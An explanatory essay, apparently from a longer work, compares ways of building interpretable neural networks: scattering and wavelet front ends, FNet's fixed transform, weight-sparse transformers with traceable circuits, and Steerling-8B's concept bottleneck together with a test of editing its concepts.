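Of the three approaches tested on handwritten digits, fixed scattering learns the least and has the lowest error rate. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) reports an error rate of 0.8% for fixed scattering with a linear classifier, compared with 2.8% for the calculated network and 2% to 3% for Lehmer units. On CIFAR-10, fixed scattering is right 72.3% of the time and the calculated network 62%. Fixed scattering is therefore the best starting point for someone who needs a readable image classifier for an easy task.

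Stopping there loses much more accuracy on harder tasks. Fixed scattering is 19 points behind an ordinary 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 43 points behind ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Digits differ mainly in the shape of their strokes, and most of the variation within each class comes from small shifts and distortions, which scattering is built to ignore. Photographs of dogs also vary in breed, pose and background, so the network has to combine many local patterns, and the labels are lost in those combinations.

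The cases where a small readable model matched or beat a large one also involved signals that a few shapes or frequencies can describe fairly well, such as a worn bearing, a bird's song or a peak in a map of matter. Heartbeats can probably be described this way too, but everyday sounds and natural speech seem more complex, as photographs are.

A builder can test whether a new task needs hidden layers by training two back ends on the same readable features, one linear and one with hidden layers. For the rational Gaussian heartbeat detector, the linear back end would need 11 parameters (a weight for each of the ten features and a bias), compared with 181 in the existing one. Together with the wavelet layer, it would have 42 parameters, and a cardiologist could see exactly how much each wavelet added to a classification. If the linear version is nearly as accurate, there is little reason to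 keep the hidden units. If it is much worse, an additive model would show how much of the gap comes from curved responses to single features and how much from interactions between them.

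## Applying the idea to large language, image and speech models

The wavelet layer's parameters would lose their meaning in a language model such as GPT-3 because text has no physical quantity for a wavelet to measure. In audio, a filter's centre frequency has a meaning before training begins because the samples are evenly spaced in time, each one measures air pressure, and the average of two pressures is another pressure.

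A language model receives a list of numbers that stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If "dog" is number 5,000 in the vocabulary and "tax" is number 5,001, their average means nothing. The model therefore uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of learned numbers. The numbers within an embedding come in an arbitrary order, like the units of a hidden layer. Tokens do have a real order in the text, so a program can calculate a frequency such as one cycle every eight tokens, but that frequency describes nothing a reader cares about. English grammar does not repeat every eight tokens, and inserting "very" near the start of a paragraph shifts every later token by one place but hardly changes the meaning.

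Images fall in between. Pixels lie on a spatial grid, so a wavelet's size and angle describe a visible pattern, such as fine vertical stripes. In a medical scan with a known scale, a designer could express a cutoff in cycles per millimetre. In an ordinary photograph, the same stripes could belong to a distant zebra or a nearby shirt, which is probably why the scattering networks described earlier needed learned mixing between their wavelets.

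### A speech recogniser with a fixed front end

Whisper, the speech recogniser OpenAI presented in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), is a useful test of how a readable first stage affects a large network. Its input has a physical axis, and its front end is an ordinary mel filterbank. According to *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications* (2023), a program resamples the sound to 16,000 samples per second and computes a log-mel spectrogram with the standard window settings. *A comparative analysis between Conformer-Transducer, Whisper, and wav2vec2* (2023) reports that Whisper uses 80 mel bands and was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled audio.

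At 100 windows a second, each second of speech becomes 8,000 readable numbers. But the front end that computes them contains none of the 74 million learned parameters in the base version of Whisper. Two convolutional layers mix the 80 bands into 512 channels, none of which has a label in hertz, and a stack of transformer layers then processes those channels. If Whisper transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", a reader can't tell from the spectrogram why the network produced the wrong word, even though the spectrogram shows the sound it received.

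Making the filterbank trainable would barely change this. A complete LEAF front end with 80 bands has 560 parameters, less than 0.001% of the base model's total. A fixed-form layer can make up a sixth of a heartbeat detector, but in a large speech model it is a tiny interpretable part, and the rest of the network remains opaque.

### A language model with a fixed transform

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normally use attention to move information between tokens. Attention calculates from the text how much each position should draw on every other one. *FNet* (2021) replaced attention with a Fourier transform, which has no parameters. The transform runs along both the token positions and the entries of each embedding, and the network keeps the real part of the result.

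A transform over four positions shows what this does. Take one embedding entry for each word in "dogs chase cats today". Apart from a constant factor, the real parts of the four outputs are

dogs + chase + cats + today

dogs − cats

dogs − chase + cats − today

dogs − cats

A residual connection then adds the original value at each position, so the second position holds "chase + dogs − cats". *FNetAR* (2021), which adapts the design to generate text one token at a time, argues that this addition is the main reason not to regard the operation as a genuine Fourier transform. It is better understood as a fixed rule for combining tokens. *FNet* similarly describes the transform as an effective way to give later calculations access to every token.

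With this rule, FNet reached 92% to 97% of the accuracy of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. At least on these tests, a language model can therefore do without learned attention and lose a moderate amount of accuracy.

The resulting model is no easier to interpret, though. The transform's coefficients are all known, but they are the same for every sentence, so they can't show how the model handled a particular one. With attention, an analyst can at least plot which tokens each position drew on, although the plot is an uncertain guide to why the model gave its answer. Replacing attention also leaves in place the feed-forward sublayers, which contain about two-thirds of the weights in each BERT layer. FNet has fewer parameters than BERT, but the remaining ones are no easier to interpret. A fixed formula makes a layer interpretable only when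 its inputs and outputs are quantities that people can already describe.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

A designer can restrict how a language model's parameters interact, even if no physical unit can give those parameters a meaning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons, as in superposition.

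After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and steadily reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. The program still calculates corrections for the weights at zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if its next correction is large enough. The network also keeps only about a quarter of its activations, the values that pass between its parts.

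To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. It removes a neuron or channel by freezing its output at the average over the training data. Gao and colleagues then count the nonzero weights that connect the parts of each remaining circuit and take the geometric mean of the counts over the tasks.

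Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted their training data about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the parts that the pruning program found were needed for the task and could also do it alone.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the place where the closing mark belongs. A person can follow the whole calculation, as Lipton's test of simulatability requires, but only for this task.

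A task about nested lists, where the model must close either one bracket or two, gives better evidence that the circuits are right. The circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. From the weights, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

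They interpreted only three tasks in this detail. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other jobs. A small circuit can also be hard to find if the task isn't known in advance. For example, the six channels in the main part of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

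When the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more weights to zero makes a model's circuits smaller and easier to read, but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and performance, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer connections. Larger models are therefore easier to interpret at the same level of performance. But Gao and colleagues have not yet been able to preserve this advantage beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

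The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, but they gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through a block. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

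They therefore also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. When they switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's values, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary.

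### Reading one weight at a time

Even in a small circuit, a weight may not have a single meaning, because it may do different things in different texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by setting one weight to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote short rules, as Python functions, to describe where these changes occurred. One rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark".

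To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. With L₀ for the normal loss, L₁ for the loss without the weight and L₂ for the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, the share of the effect recovered is

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 1.300 to 1.310, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 1.302, recovering 80% of the effect. A weight passes if its best rule recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules such as "always".

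The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The stricter test averages the scores over ten samples of new text and requires a weight to pass reliably.

| Model | One sample of new text | Ten samples, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

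The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the share of weights with a short, reliable description about sixfold, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in either sparse model still have no such description. The test is also narrower than a full explanation, because a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. Unlike a cutoff in hertz, the description comes from a search after training, and the design does not guarantee that one exists.

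### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Another approach is to make the model express its predictions through named concepts, instead of trying to read individual weights. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept is present, then bases its answer on those estimates. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, reports that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it can discard useful information not covered by the chosen concepts. Concept bottlenecks were first used with images and tabular data, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) describes their use in the core structure of language models as a recent development.

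Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has trained a language model of this kind with about 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe an early version of the mechanism. An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and multiplies it by a learned list for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first rebuilds the hidden state from concepts:

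h̄ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + r

Each k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a named concept is present, and K is that concept's learned list of numbers. The u and U terms do the same for concepts the model discovers in training. The residual, r, carries whatever the concepts miss. The 2025 description had no separate residual, but Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), includes one.

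Because everything after the concepts is a sum, each token's score divides exactly into contributions. For a token with the learned list w, the contribution of concept i is

kᵢ × (Kᵢ · w)

For example, the score for the word "verdict" might be 3.6, with 2.1 from a concept for court proceedings, 0.4 from formal tone, 0.8 from a discovered concept and 0.3 from the residual. Setting the first concept to zero would lower the score to 1.5, and the user could predict this exactly without running the model again. The effect over many generated tokens is harder to predict, because each new token changes the network's next input.

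The names come from labelled training data. Madsen and colleagues collected hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text. The labels apply to whole passages, while the model scores each token, so training has to combine the tokens' scores. If pₜ is the model's probability that a concept is present at token t, the probability that it appears somewhere in the passage is

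P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

With three tokens at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, P is 0.64. Training pushes P towards 1 if the passage has the label. The model learns to recognise the concept, but not necessarily at the token a person would point to. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for recognising named concepts in new text.

### What the concepts cost and what they cover

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can produce several at once. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce accuracy, because the other models also differed in data, design and amount of training computation.

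Ismail and colleagues ran a better test by training models of three sizes with and without the concept module, using the same data and the same transformer. They did this for both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. In each case, average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without the module throughout training. The larger experiments of Madsen and colleagues also found a small drop in performance that did not grow with scale. The module accounts for only 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B. These results are fairly good evidence that adding a concept module reduces accuracy only slightly if other information can also pass through, although they all come from the company that sells the approach.

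The residual matters because the concepts don't explain the information that passes through it. According to Guide Labs, concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to token scores, so up to 16% comes from the residual. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the contribution of about 100,000 discovered concepts, three times the number of named ones, so the share from named concepts must be lower. Nobody chose the meanings of the discovered concepts in advance, so someone has to work them out by looking at examples, as with features found in an ordinary network.

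The concept module also sits at the end of the network, whereas a sinc layer sits at the start. It can show that a concept for court proceedings raised the score of "verdict", but the transformer that activated this concept contains most of the parameters and remains unreadable. To trace a concept back to the prompt, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that gradually replaces a mask with the real token and adds up the effects on the concept. Because this model was trained on masked tokens, the mask is a more natural starting point than the method has in most networks.

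### Whether editing a concept works

Every active concept enters the sum and so can change the scores directly. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, therefore goes too far in objecting that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because the transformer sets each concept's strength and could use small differences in it to pass on unrelated information. If strengths of 0.62 and 0.64 on "court proceedings" led to different words for reasons unrelated to courts, the concept's name would be misleading even though the arithmetic is exact.

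In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concept names are reliable enough to use for correcting mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model recognised 51 of the 144. For each case, the researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of hazard.

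The most effective standard setting, which turned off concepts linked to hazards, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the labels had given precise control, turning off concepts linked to a hazard should have made the model less likely to report it, so the results look more like the effect of a general disturbance.

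The experiment does not rule out useful control in other tasks. The version Guide Labs had released was a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, so medical triage was an awkward test for it. Basu and colleagues also chose concepts by their statistical association with correct answers, but these may not be the concepts that cause the answer. They describe the concept library as medical, although Guide Labs built it from web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. It would be worth repeating the test with an instruction-following version and adding an unedited second run to measure how many answers change by chance.

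An ordinary model gave somewhat better results in the same study. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers calculated the average difference between its internal values for recognised and missed hazards, then added that difference at high strength while the model wrote its answers. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Both methods left most of the errors uncorrected. The two models differ in many ways, so the result does not show that post-hoc editing is better in general, but building named features into a model evidently does not guarantee better control.

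### The gap to the leading models

Steerling-8B is small by the standards of late 2026, and even by those of 2020. Ismail and colleagues estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. That gives about 7 × 10²² operations for Steerling-8B, which has 8.4 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than four times as much computation to train and has about 20 times as many parameters. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average, but both date from 2023.

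The weight-sparse models are much further behind. They have at most tens of millions of nonzero parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues name matching GPT-3's ability as a goal for future work. If the present compute ratio held, training a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training GPT-3 did. The circuits that people have fully traced in sparse models only close quotation marks and brackets, whereas the leading models of late 2026 can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

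Cost is a smaller obstacle for concept models. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model as large as the leading ones, so a developer could probably afford to add one. The benefit to the developer is less clear. The module would show some of the influences on each token, but a model working on a day-long task makes a long series of decisions, and most of the calculation behind each one would still happen before the concept module.
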